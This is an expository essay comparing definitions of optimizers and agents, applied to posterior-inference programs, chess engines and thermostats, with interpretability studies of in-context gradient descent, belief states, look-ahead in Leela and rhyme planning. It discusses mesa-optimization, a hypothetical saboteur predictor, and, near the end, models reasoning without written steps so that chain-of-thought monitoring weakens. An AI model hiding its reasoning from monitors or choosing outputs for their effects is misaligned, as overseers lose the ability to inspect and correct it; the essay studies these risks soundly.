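We can't tell much about whether a program plans from the name of its algorithm. We learn more from which quantities the search may vary, which it must hold fixed, and what a high score means.

| Task | Free | Held fixed | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the fall in deposits | The explanation | The observed fall | A good fit to evidence and prior |
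| Infer what a bank did, given that it got funding | The bank's actions and its luck | The funding, and how banks usually behave | A likely route to the funding |
| Plan how to get funding | The policy | The dynamics | Funding is likely if the bank follows the policy |
| Write a theory piece by piece | The pieces | The data and the prior | A good fit to evidence and prior |

The second task is the hardest to classify. A predictor with no policy of its own can do it, and anyone can request it by asking a conditional question. If the predictor has learned mostly from competent bankers and luck plays a small part, its answer will be close to what a planner would recommend. The predictor still hasn't chosen anything, because the competence comes from the bankers in its data. But a person or scaffold that carries out the first move in the answer turns the inference into a decision.

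## Which definitions of optimizer and agent include posterior search

AI safety researchers have defined "optimizer" and "agent" in several incompatible ways, so whether a predictor that never chooses an action can be either one depends on the definition. Four systems show where the definitions differ. The Metropolis sampler and the variational optimizer both search for the cause of the bank's lost deposits. A chess engine searches ahead through possible moves and plays the best one it finds. A thermostat turns on a heater whenever the room is colder than a set temperature.

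### Search on a represented objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in the bottle, because only its designer did any searching. The thermostat is not one either, for the same reason, but the chess engine is.

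The variational optimizer also meets the definition, because it searches over distributions and its code contains the score it is raising, the evidence lower bound. Hubinger and colleagues don't require the candidates to be actions. They count learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search over the weights of a network.

The definition doesn't clearly include or exclude the Metropolis sampler. The sampler computes a score for each hypothesis and favors high-scoring ones, but it doesn't maximize the score. To sample correctly, it has to spend a fifth of its time on seasonal withdrawals, the explanation with the lowest score. After each step, the program has some probability of being at each hypothesis, and the divergence between these probabilities and the posterior never increases. The sampler therefore reduces this divergence, but no line of its code computes it.

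Posterior search over a large space of theories probably counts as optimization. Suppose all the priors are equal, and ten theories in a million make the data a billion times more probable than the rest do. A working sampler then spends 99.99 percent of its time on those ten, which is hard to distinguish from searching for high scores.

Hubinger and colleagues wrote their definition with trained networks in mind. Training searches for good weights, and it may find a network that runs a search of its own, which they call a *mesa-optimizer*. A transformer that ran gradient descent internally to fit the data in its input would qualify, even if accuracy were its only objective. They worry about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, especially one that generalizes to the real world. They assume that internal search is a good sign of a coherent objective, but admit in a footnote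 that they don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient. Posterior search suggests that search isn't sufficient, at least for an unsafe objective. Its objective is coherent, but a high score only means that a hypothesis is a good explanation for a fall in deposits that has already happened.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski objects in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that this definition covers only half of what people mean by optimization. In *selection*, a process can try any candidate, find out how good it is and try another, and only the final output matters. In *control*, a system gets one path through the world, and each decision affects which options remain. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile.

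His main example of selection is simulated annealing, which is a Metropolis sampler with a falling temperature. As it cools, it accepts fewer moves to worse candidates and settles on a good one. Our sampler works the same way without the cooling, so it is also selection, as is the variational optimizer. The thermostat is a controller. The chess engine is a controller with selection inside it, because each move it plays changes the game, but it chooses that move by trying out many that it never plays.

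Demski's complaint about Hubinger and colleagues is that a controller can be powerful without searching at all. A plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment, and a guided missile may steer by formula. He suspects that controllers start to resemble agents somewhere before they reach the chess engine's level. A predictor has the opposite profile, with a great deal of selection and no control over anything outside the computation. (Inside it, choosing which candidate to evaluate next is a small control problem.)

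The boundary between selection and control is hard to draw precisely. Demski considers defining selection as optimization in which only the end result counts, but evolution is a counterexample, because it is clearly selection and every generation has to survive. He suggests that the two terms may describe kinds of analysis more than kinds of system. We can analyze the sampler as selection by asking how close its samples come to the posterior, or as control by asking what happens to the bank after someone reads them. The second question has an answer for every system with an output, so being able to ask it doesn't make the sampler a controller.

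Demski also compares the distinction to the one between a map and the territory it represents. Suppose the bank wants the cheapest loan. It can enter every lender's terms in a spreadsheet and go down the list, or phone the lenders one by one, keeping the best offer so far in either case. The algorithm is the same, but the phone calls may alarm the lenders. Posterior search runs on the map, since considering the rumor hypothesis doesn't start a rumor. The chess engine's search also runs on a map, but it differs from posterior search in that the engine then plays its move.

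### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes systems by when they do the work. A *direct* optimizer computes a solution from scratch for each new problem, while an *amortized* one, as in amortized inference, applies a function it has already learned. In the notation of variational inference, the two solve

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L\big(f_\phi(x_i),\, \theta_i^*\big).$$

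On the left, $\theta$ describes an approximate posterior for a single observation $x$. On the right, $f_\phi$ is a network that outputs such descriptions, and $L$ measures its error on examples with known solutions. Millidge's mathematical example of direct optimization is therefore variational inference. The Metropolis sampler is also direct, because it starts over for each question. Strong chess engines usually combine direct and amortized optimization, as AlphaZero does, while the thermostat does neither.

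Millidge expects direct optimizers to be more dangerous. With enough computing power, a planner can behave in ways completely unlike its past behavior. An amortized system stays close to its training data, and more computing power only helps it model that data better. This contrast fits planners better than it fits posterior search. Millidge writes that with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the optimal solution and an amortized one finds the Bayesian posterior over solutions. When the problem is inference, the optimal solution is the posterior, so both converge on the same answer if they use the same model.

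Direct inference can still produce surprising results. Millidge points out that a network trained on today's text can't be expected to produce a textbook from the year 2100, because no such book is in the distribution it is learning. A direct search over theories doesn't have this limit and may find an explanation that no human has thought of, which is a good reason to want a powerful predictor to use direct search. But the result would be a new theory, whereas the extreme behavior that Millidge associates with direct optimizers comes from searching over actions.

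### Swapping the objective

Another test is whether someone can replace the objective without changing the search procedure. Unlike a table of stored answers, gradient descent passes this test, because it will minimize whatever differentiable function it is given.

The Metropolis sampler passes this test easily, because its target function can be replaced without changing the rest of the algorithm. In the example of the bank choosing between selling assets and betting on a currency, a programmer can replace prior times likelihood with the exponential of the expected reward. The same loop of proposals and acceptances then samples plans instead of explanations, and it spends about 400 times as long on the sale as on the bet. The variational optimizer allows the same change. The goals of a chess engine and a thermostat can also be replaced, since the engine can search for the quickest way to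 lose and the thermostat can be set to a new temperature.

All four systems pass, so the test can't show which of them is an agent now. It shows more about how little work it would take to build one. An amortized predictor is somewhat harder to turn into an agent, because giving it a new objective generally means retraining the network. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises another problem with a related property, which Alex Flint calls redirectability. Changing almost any part of a system changes where it ends up, so the property doesn't reveal which part is the agent.

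### The causal test for agents

Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A company that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent under this definition, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

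Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70 percent of the time. The test has four steps:

1. **Separate events from mechanisms.** The events are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each event has a mechanism behind it: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese.
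2. **Change one mechanism and hold the others fixed.** The experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. Going right now succeeds only 30 percent of the time, so the mouse switches to going left. The experimenter draws an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule. Changing the ice produces another arrow.
3. **Find out what matters for its own sake.** The experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Nothing lies downstream of the cheese, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse's response to the cheese mechanism counts as a response to something it values in itself.
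4. **Disconnect the choice from its effects.** If the choice no longer influences the mouse's position, the mouse has no reason to respond to where the cheese is. If the response disappears, the mouse was responding because of what its choice would bring about.

An arrow that passes steps 3 and 4 identifies a decision at one end and a goal at the other.

The thermostat fails the test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because its weights are frozen. A chess engine that takes the rules as input passes on its own, since its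 search returns different moves when the rules change.

For posterior search, suppose the predictor publishes its answer, and a high probability for the rumor makes customers withdraw money. How nervous the publication makes customers doesn't affect the answer, because the score contains only the prior and the likelihood of last month's fall. Other changes to the world do affect it, and the rumor's probability drops if the predictor learns that rumors usually cause smaller falls. Step 4 excludes this case because the probability would drop even if nobody read the answer. Neither the sampler nor the variational optimizer is an agent with respect to the bank.

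However, the test's result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues apply the test to an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning, in which the critic predicts the reward of each action and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The test classifies the critic as a decision-maker, even though the critic's utility is only the accuracy of its prediction. It also classifies the variational optimizer as a decision-maker if the variables include the evidence lower bound, although the goal it finds is then inside the computation. Changing the bound changes the distribution the optimizer settles on, and this response would disappear if the optimizer's choice of distribution no longer affected the bound.

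The actor-critic system also shows that parts can together form an agent with a goal that none of them has alone. The actor just follows the critic's advice and the critic just aims for accuracy, but together they seek reward. A seemingly reasonable diagram that doesn't treat the actor as an agent leads to the wrong conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano raised this problem in 2019.

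Searching only within a model doesn't solve this when the candidates are actions. In another of their examples, a recommender system chooses content to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not real clicks. But if its designers fitted the model to data from real users, a change in how content influences people would change the model and therefore the recommendations. In the causal sense, the system is adapting to how it influences people.

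### Measuring goals from behavior

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that comes in degrees. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. The measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, compares two predictions of the system's choices: one that assumes it pursues a utility function $U$ with some level of skill, and one that assumes it chooses at random. For a single decision $D$ with observation $s$,

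$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $|D|$ is the number of options, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the hypothetical policy favors better ones. For example, a mouse that sees the cheese might go toward it 80 percent of the time, with a utility of 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The best fit is $\beta = \log 2$, which predicts 80 percent. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because random choice would be equally unlikely to produce either behavior.

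MacDermott and colleagues ran small experiments on a grid with a cliff and gusts of wind. The score fell toward zero as they mixed more random moves into a policy. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies could succeed by luck. The score stayed between 32 and 36 when an algorithm instead searched for the utility function that best explained the behavior. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behavior looked like the pursuit of a narrower goal.

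MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any utility function it can't affect, so a predictor whose answers don't affect a bank has no measurable goal for it. When the answers do affect the bank, the measure can mislead. Suppose a predictor issues a warning or an all-clear every month, and a warning always raises the chance of a bank run by the same amount. If an honest predictor finds bad evidence in half the months, a utility function that depends only on whether a run occurs predicts its answers no better than a coin flip, and the score is zero. If the evidence is bad in 90 percent of months, the same honest predictor scores 0.37, which makes it look as if it is trying, imperfectly, to cause runs.

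The causal test separates the honest predictor from the saboteur. If warnings stop affecting depositors, the honest predictor keeps issuing them, while a saboteur that learns of the change has no reason to. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not hold under other conditions, and suggest that measuring under interventions could help. They also object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism, and that the same mouse counts as an agent or not depending on whether the diagram labels any variables as mechanisms.

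The choice of target matters just as much for MEG. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed toward its own outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goals for the text it writes. For a randomized system, the calculation at least shows how strongly the system favors some outputs over others. If we treat each sample as a decision and the log of prior times likelihood as its utility, the Metropolis sampler fits the formula exactly with $\beta = 1$. The sampler scores 0.06, while a program that always reports the rival's interest rate scores the maximum, 1.10.

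Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, do not require influence on the world. They ask whether a machine's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about hidden parts of a decision problem it is solving. Even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which its internal state influences the hidden state, although these "actions" exist only in the interpretation. A sealed-off predictor that MEG scores at zero could therefore still have actions under such an interpretation. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, Biehl and Virgo ignore how the machine came to exist.

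| Test | Metropolis sampler | Variational optimizer | Chess engine | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search for high scores | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selection or control | Selection | Selection | Control, using selection | Control |
| Direct or amortized | Direct | Direct | Usually both | Neither |
| Objective can be swapped | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts if its effects on the world change | No | No | Yes, if it receives the new rules | Only together with its designers |
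| A goal for the world predicts its behavior | No, if its output has no effects | No, if its output has no effects | Yes | Yes |

Only the last two tests concern effects on the world, and they also most clearly separate the two inference programs from the chess engine.

### The three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues break agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. *Affordances* are the actions available to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can't move, may be very intelligent but has none. *Goal-directedness* is the drive to bring about some outcomes over others. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most cases of losing control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, limits affordances by outputting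 only probabilities, and is meant to have no goals.

They define a goal as something that breaks a symmetry. Winning at chess is no better than losing until someone chooses a goal, and a chess program treats the two differently only because of that choice. They argue that training a classifier on log likelihood involves no such choice, because the penalty follows the same formula whichever class is the true one. If errors on one class counted double, the classifier would have a preference.

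In the bank example, an unweighted classifier gives the rumor a probability of 0.32. Doubling the weight of the rumor cases raises this to 0.48. But a classifier with no preference would also give 0.48 if the odds of a rumor were twice as high in its training data. A preference and a prior belief can therefore produce the same classifier, and we can't tell from its outputs alone which one it has. The claim that a predictor has no goal depends on its prior reflecting what its designers believe, without extra weight for answers they would like to hear.

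Bengio and colleagues also hold that a goal requires a persistent state to keep track of it, but this is true only in a loose sense. A chess network can choose each move from the current position, with no memory of the previous move, and still play to win, because its preference for winning is in its weights.

A critic of the paper raised a more basic objection in an online discussion, arguing that almost any system looks harmless under some description. A language model, for example, is "merely" predicting the next token. Similarly, an AI trained to classify chess moves by quality is a classifier, so by Bengio and colleagues' standard it has no goal. But if someone treats its outputs as moves and plays them, it becomes a chess player without any change to the model.

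The reply is that the distinction depends on how training selected the outputs, whatever they are called. An agent is worrying because its outputs are chosen to cause a certain result, so they would change if people responded to them differently. A classifier's outputs are judged against a standard that doesn't depend on the response. Suppose the move classifier is connected to a program that always plays the lowest-rated move. If the classifier learned from a fixed set of correct labels, it still rates good moves highly, and the pair loses. If training had instead selected ratings by the results of games played through this program, good moves would get low ratings, because the program would then play them and win. Both versions output numbers between zero and one, but only the second passes the causal test, because its ratings were selected for the results they cause.

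This reply answers the objection as stated but leaves part of the problem. A chess move's quality is how much it helps to win, so the labels already contain the results of somebody's planning. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a commentary on Millidge's post, notes that an amortized function usually learns solutions that a direct optimizer found. If a rule is added to play the top-rated move, the rule and even an honestly trained classifier together make a strong player, just as the critic and the actor together seek reward. An explanation of the bank's losses is harder to convert like this, because there is no obvious way to "play" the most probable cause.

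Scientist AI is supposed to answer questions of both kinds. Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, acting on the answers, and telling it what happened.

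## What has been found inside trained networks

Anyone can read the code of a Metropolis sampler or a chess engine to see what it searches over and what score it uses. A trained network has no such code, only millions or billions of weights. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer depends on what happens inside a system, so applying it to a network means looking for a search in those weights. Since 2022, researchers have found signs of inference in small networks trained to predict sequences, and signs of planning in networks that play games and in at least one language model.

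### Gradient descent in the layers of a transformer

Most of these experiments used transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. A transformer turns its input into a sequence of *tokens*, such as words, numbers or the squares of a chessboard, and processes them in a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called *attention* lets a token receive information from other tokens. The layer computes a *query* for the current token, and a *key* and a *value* for each of the others. It adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query.

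This arithmetic can perform a step of gradient descent, as Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Suppose a bank's customers withdrew 4, 2 and 1 million dollars on three successive days, and a network has to predict the fourth. A simple model multiplies each day's withdrawals by a fixed number $w$ to get the next day's. Its squared error on the two known transitions is

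$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 4w)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2w)^2.$$

Starting from $w = 0$, one gradient step with a step size of 0.04 gives $w = 0.04 \times (4 \times 2 + 2 \times 1) = 0.4$, so the forecast is 0.4 million. (The best fit is $w = 0.5$.)

An attention layer can produce the same forecast without storing $w$. The query is the latest figure, 1. The keys are the earlier figures, 4 and 2, and the values are the figures that followed them, 2 and 1. In linear attention, the simplest form, each value's weight is its key times the query. The weighted sum is 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10, and scaling it by 0.04 gives 0.4 again.

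Von Oswald and colleagues trained attention-only transformers on simple regression problems, with the examples in the input. The trained networks either behaved very much like models fitted by gradient descent or matched the weights the researchers had worked out by hand.

These networks were trained on regression problems, so a regression algorithm was a natural thing for them to learn. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers to predict the next value in a sequence of numbers. A new random system generated each sequence, so memorizing any one system would not help. The early layers learned to pair each value with the one before it (in the bank example, 4 with 2 and 2 with 1), and the later layers fitted a model to these pairs. Networks with several layers also learned to rescale their inputs so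 that each step made more progress. With only one number to fit, this amounts to choosing a better step size. For example, a step size of 0.05 instead of 0.04 takes $w$ from 0 to 0.5 in one step.

The evidence is strongest for the simplest networks. A trained network with one linear attention layer reached the same error as one step of gradient descent. In a six-layer version, replacing the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 barely reduced accuracy. The evidence is less direct for standard transformers, which contain nonlinear steps. As sequences got longer, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell almost exactly as the proposed algorithm's errors do when it runs for three and seven steps. Linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a quantity off a network's activations, recovered the next value more accurately from deeper layers. These results support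 the idea that the networks run the proposed algorithm but don't prove it, since two different algorithms can make the same errors.

The learned algorithm is a form of Bayesian inference. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that it finds the most probable model under the correct prior and likelihood. If the noise and the prior on $w$ are both Gaussian, the most probable $w$ is also the posterior mean, so the forecast matches the average forecast over all models, weighted by their posterior probability. But these networks output a single number without a probability, so the experiments don't show whether they track uncertainty.

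### The dispute over "mesa-optimization"

Both papers call the trained networks mesa-optimizers, Hubinger and colleagues' term for networks that run their own search. Commenters debated the earlier study's result under a forum post about it, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. One, writing as davidad, called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

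Another participant accepted that the networks run an internal optimization but doubted that it was the worrying kind. They argued that whether an optimizer tends to seek power depends on what its objective measures. If the objective doesn't depend on the real-world consequences of outputs, much of the usual discussion of dangerous optimizers doesn't apply. The reply was that the published definition doesn't mention consequences, and that a definition requiring them would also exclude the gradient descent used to train neural networks, which is generally called optimization.

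The blogger nostalgebraist objected to the label on different grounds, arguing that the networks can't adapt to a new objective. Unless we require optimizers to be able to do this, any program counts as one, because we can always invent a function that is highest when the program does what it does. On this view, the networks perform gradient descent on squared error, but they don't contain a general gradient descent procedure that could be applied to other objectives.

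The bank example supports much of this objection. If we fitted $w$ by absolute error instead of squared error, the first step would use only the sign of each error and give 0.04 × (4 + 2) = 0.24. The attention layer has no setting that switches between the two calculations, so switching would mean finding new weights.

The networks can still fit a model to new kinds of examples, though always by the same measure of error. When von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained networks ordinary regression problems, the errors fell as the number of examples grew. The networks fit the data less well than a proper regression would, partly because they also paired each answer with the next, unrelated question.

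Whether these networks meet the published definition depends on what it means to represent an objective explicitly. In the bank example, the squared error at $w = 0$ is 2.5. The attention layer computes the adjustment that reduces this error, but never the error itself. The case that these networks meet the definition is therefore weaker than davidad's comment suggests. Even if they do meet it, their objective only measures how well a model fits numbers already in the input.

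It is also unclear how far the result extends to language models. One gradient step on a linear model is a linear operation, so it isn't very surprising that a linear layer can learn it. A language model that sees a few English words with their French translations may already have the next translation in its weights, and may need the examples only to identify the task. Von Oswald and colleagues say more work is needed outside their controlled setting.

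### Belief states in the residual stream

A network can also represent a posterior without searching for it. Suppose a source repeats a cycle of three digits: a 0, a 1 and a digit chosen by a coin flip. An observer who starts reading at a random point has to infer where in the cycle the source is. After reading "01", the observer knows that the coin-flip digit comes next. After reading "10", the observer should consider the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 equally likely to come next. The next digit is a 1 with probability 0.5 in both cases, but the digit after that will be a 0 in the first case and a 1 with probability 0.75 in the second.

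Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) use this process in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* to explain what they expected to find in trained networks. They call the observer's probabilities for the hidden states a *belief state*. They predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next token would represent different belief states differently, even when they imply the same next token. These representations would be in its residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

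One of the processes Shai and colleagues tested has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief about the hidden states is a point in a triangle, and the points that Bayes' rule can produce form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's residual stream to the correct beliefs. The map's output closely resembled the predicted fractal, and the resemblance grew during training. The resemblance also held when they fitted the map on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed, so the fitting procedure had not created it.

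The other process has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. The distances between these beliefs in the network closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (a perfect match would be 1). Distances between next-token predictions explained the network's distances much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.31. No single layer contained the whole belief state, so the researchers had to combine all the layers to recover it.

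These experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. For natural language, a complete belief state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network would have to compress it. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the networks update their beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. In processes this small, the exact update takes one matrix multiplication and a rescaling, without any need to propose and score hypotheses. The result is therefore evidence that prediction training can produce inference, but it doesn't show that the networks learn to search.

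### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate program for searching ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, chooses a move in a single pass. Each square of the board is a token, so the researchers could look for information about a future move on the square where the piece would land.

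In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's pawn has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should influence its choice of the knight move. To test this, they used *activation patching*. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied its activations for one square into the run on the original position, and measured how the probability of the correct move changed.

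Across 22,500 difficult puzzles, patching the square of the third move in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to about 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, patching the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The researchers also found an attention head that passes information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent in an untrained copy of the network.

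Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't, so these figures don't describe its play in general. They also didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, which would be closer to a search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the same network processes several possible sequences of moves and looks as far as seven moves ahead. How it does so varies considerably with the position.

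### When look-ahead doesn't decide the move

The network can find the winning move and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", nearly half of which end in checkmate. The network still showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy.

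The late layers seemed to be replacing the solution with safer play. Sandmann and colleagues found that 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice and that the network usually chose a quiet move instead of the winning one. To test this explanation, they shifted the activations in layer 13 to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more and missed 129 that it had solved before.

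Leela's network also has a separate output, called the *value head*, that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. A researcher who assumed that the network plays whichever move leads to the highest-rated position would have been wrong about nearly all of these puzzles. Finding a plausible score inside a network therefore does not show that the score controls the network's behavior.

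### Outcomes, predictions and other people's plans

Leela doesn't fit a division in which training on outcomes produces planning and training on prediction produces inference. Its network learned by predicting which moves a search program would examine most and who would win the game. Both tasks are prediction, but the search program was looking for a way to win, so a network can predict its moves better by working out where they lead.

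Training on outcomes can also produce planning. Thomas Bush and colleagues found this in 2025 in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network had learned by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game. Using probes, the researchers could tell from the network's activations where it was going to push the boxes, and they could steer it toward a different plan by changing those activations.

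Language models mostly learn by predicting text, and much of that text comes from people who planned what they wrote. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model had further training after learning to predict text, so this result doesn't show that learning to predict text is enough to produce planning.

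The way the model writes the couplet can be described as planning, because it picks an ending and writes toward it, or as inference about how a poet would finish the verse. The evidence that the model represents the last word in advance doesn't show which description is better.

### Finding the score and changing it

A more decisive experiment would find the candidates the network is evaluating and the score that ranks them, then change the score and see whether the output changes accordingly. If it does, the next question is what the score measures.

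Suppose researchers looked inside the predictor that explains the bank's losses and found its three hypotheses, each with a score. They could then make two changes:

- **Change the fit to the evidence.** If a sharp fall in deposits becomes less likely under the rumor hypothesis, with a likelihood of 0.1 instead of 0.4, a posterior search should lower the rumor's probability from 0.32 to about 0.11.
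- **Change the expected reaction.** If the network has an internal forecast of how depositors will respond to its answer, changing that forecast should make no difference to a posterior search.

If the second change altered the answer, that would be evidence that the network chooses its answers partly for their effects. The experiment resembles Kenton and colleagues' causal test, but it changes the network's model of the world instead of the world itself.

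None of the existing studies completes all four steps.

| Study | Training signal | What the network represents | What researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Oswald and colleagues | The next value in a sequence | A model fitted to the input | The data in the input |
| Shai and colleagues | The next token | Probabilities of hidden states | Nothing inside the network |
| Jenner and colleagues | A search program's moves and game results | Future moves | Information about those moves |
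| Sandmann and colleagues | A search program's moves and game results | Solutions that the late layers override | The weight on safe play |
| Bush and colleagues | Reward for solving puzzles | Planned pushes | The planned pushes |
| Anthropic's rhyme study | Text prediction, then further training | Possible rhyme words | The planned rhyme word |

The Sokoban and rhyme experiments changed the candidates themselves. They show that the network uses its plan, but not why it favored that plan. Sandmann and colleagues came closest to changing a score when they altered a preference and the moves changed with it. But that preference competes with the look-ahead, and no one has yet found the score that the look-ahead uses, if there is one. The researchers also had to measure safe play indirectly, with formulas from another chess engine.

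### Reasoning that models don't write down

When a language model writes out its reasoning, a person can read some of the candidate explanations it compared, and delete or edit one to see whether the answer changes. This shortcut is becoming less useful. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that oversight depends on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

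One of the institute's tests measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing down any steps. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the earlier models in the test was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

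A correct answer without written steps isn't enough to tell whether the model searched at all, let alone whether it searched over hypotheses or plans. Finding out would require work like Jenner and colleagues' on Leela, but on a much larger network and without a chessboard to help researchers locate the information.

Better prediction may make the problem worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their underlying network has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Changes in architecture can have the same effect. This matters for a proposal like Scientist AI, which would generate readable explanations and arguments for hard questions. As its network improved, it could answer more of those questions in a single pass, and more of any search it does would happen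 where nobody can read it.

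## Choosing which computation to run next

An inference program can rarely run every computation that might improve its answer. It will usually do better by estimating how much each computation would help and running the most promising one than by following a fixed schedule. Agents choose actions in much the same way, so even a predictor with no goals about the outside world may need a small planner to be efficient.

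Researchers call this kind of choice *metareasoning*. In the 1960s, James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they are likely to improve a later decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory around 1990. Their paper *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* treats the steps of a search as decisions in the same sense as actions in the world.

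### The value of a computation

Suppose the predictor puts the probability that the bank will fail this year at 0.30 and has time for one more simulation. Simulating how depositors react to bad news would move the estimate to 0.1 or 0.5, with equal chance. Simulating small changes in interest rates would move it to 0.28 or 0.32, also with equal chance. *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, a 1989 paper by Eric Horvitz and colleagues, values computations by the probabilities they are likely to lead to. Both simulations leave the estimate at 0.30 on average. If the predictor could expect a simulation to raise its estimate, it should have raised the estimate already.

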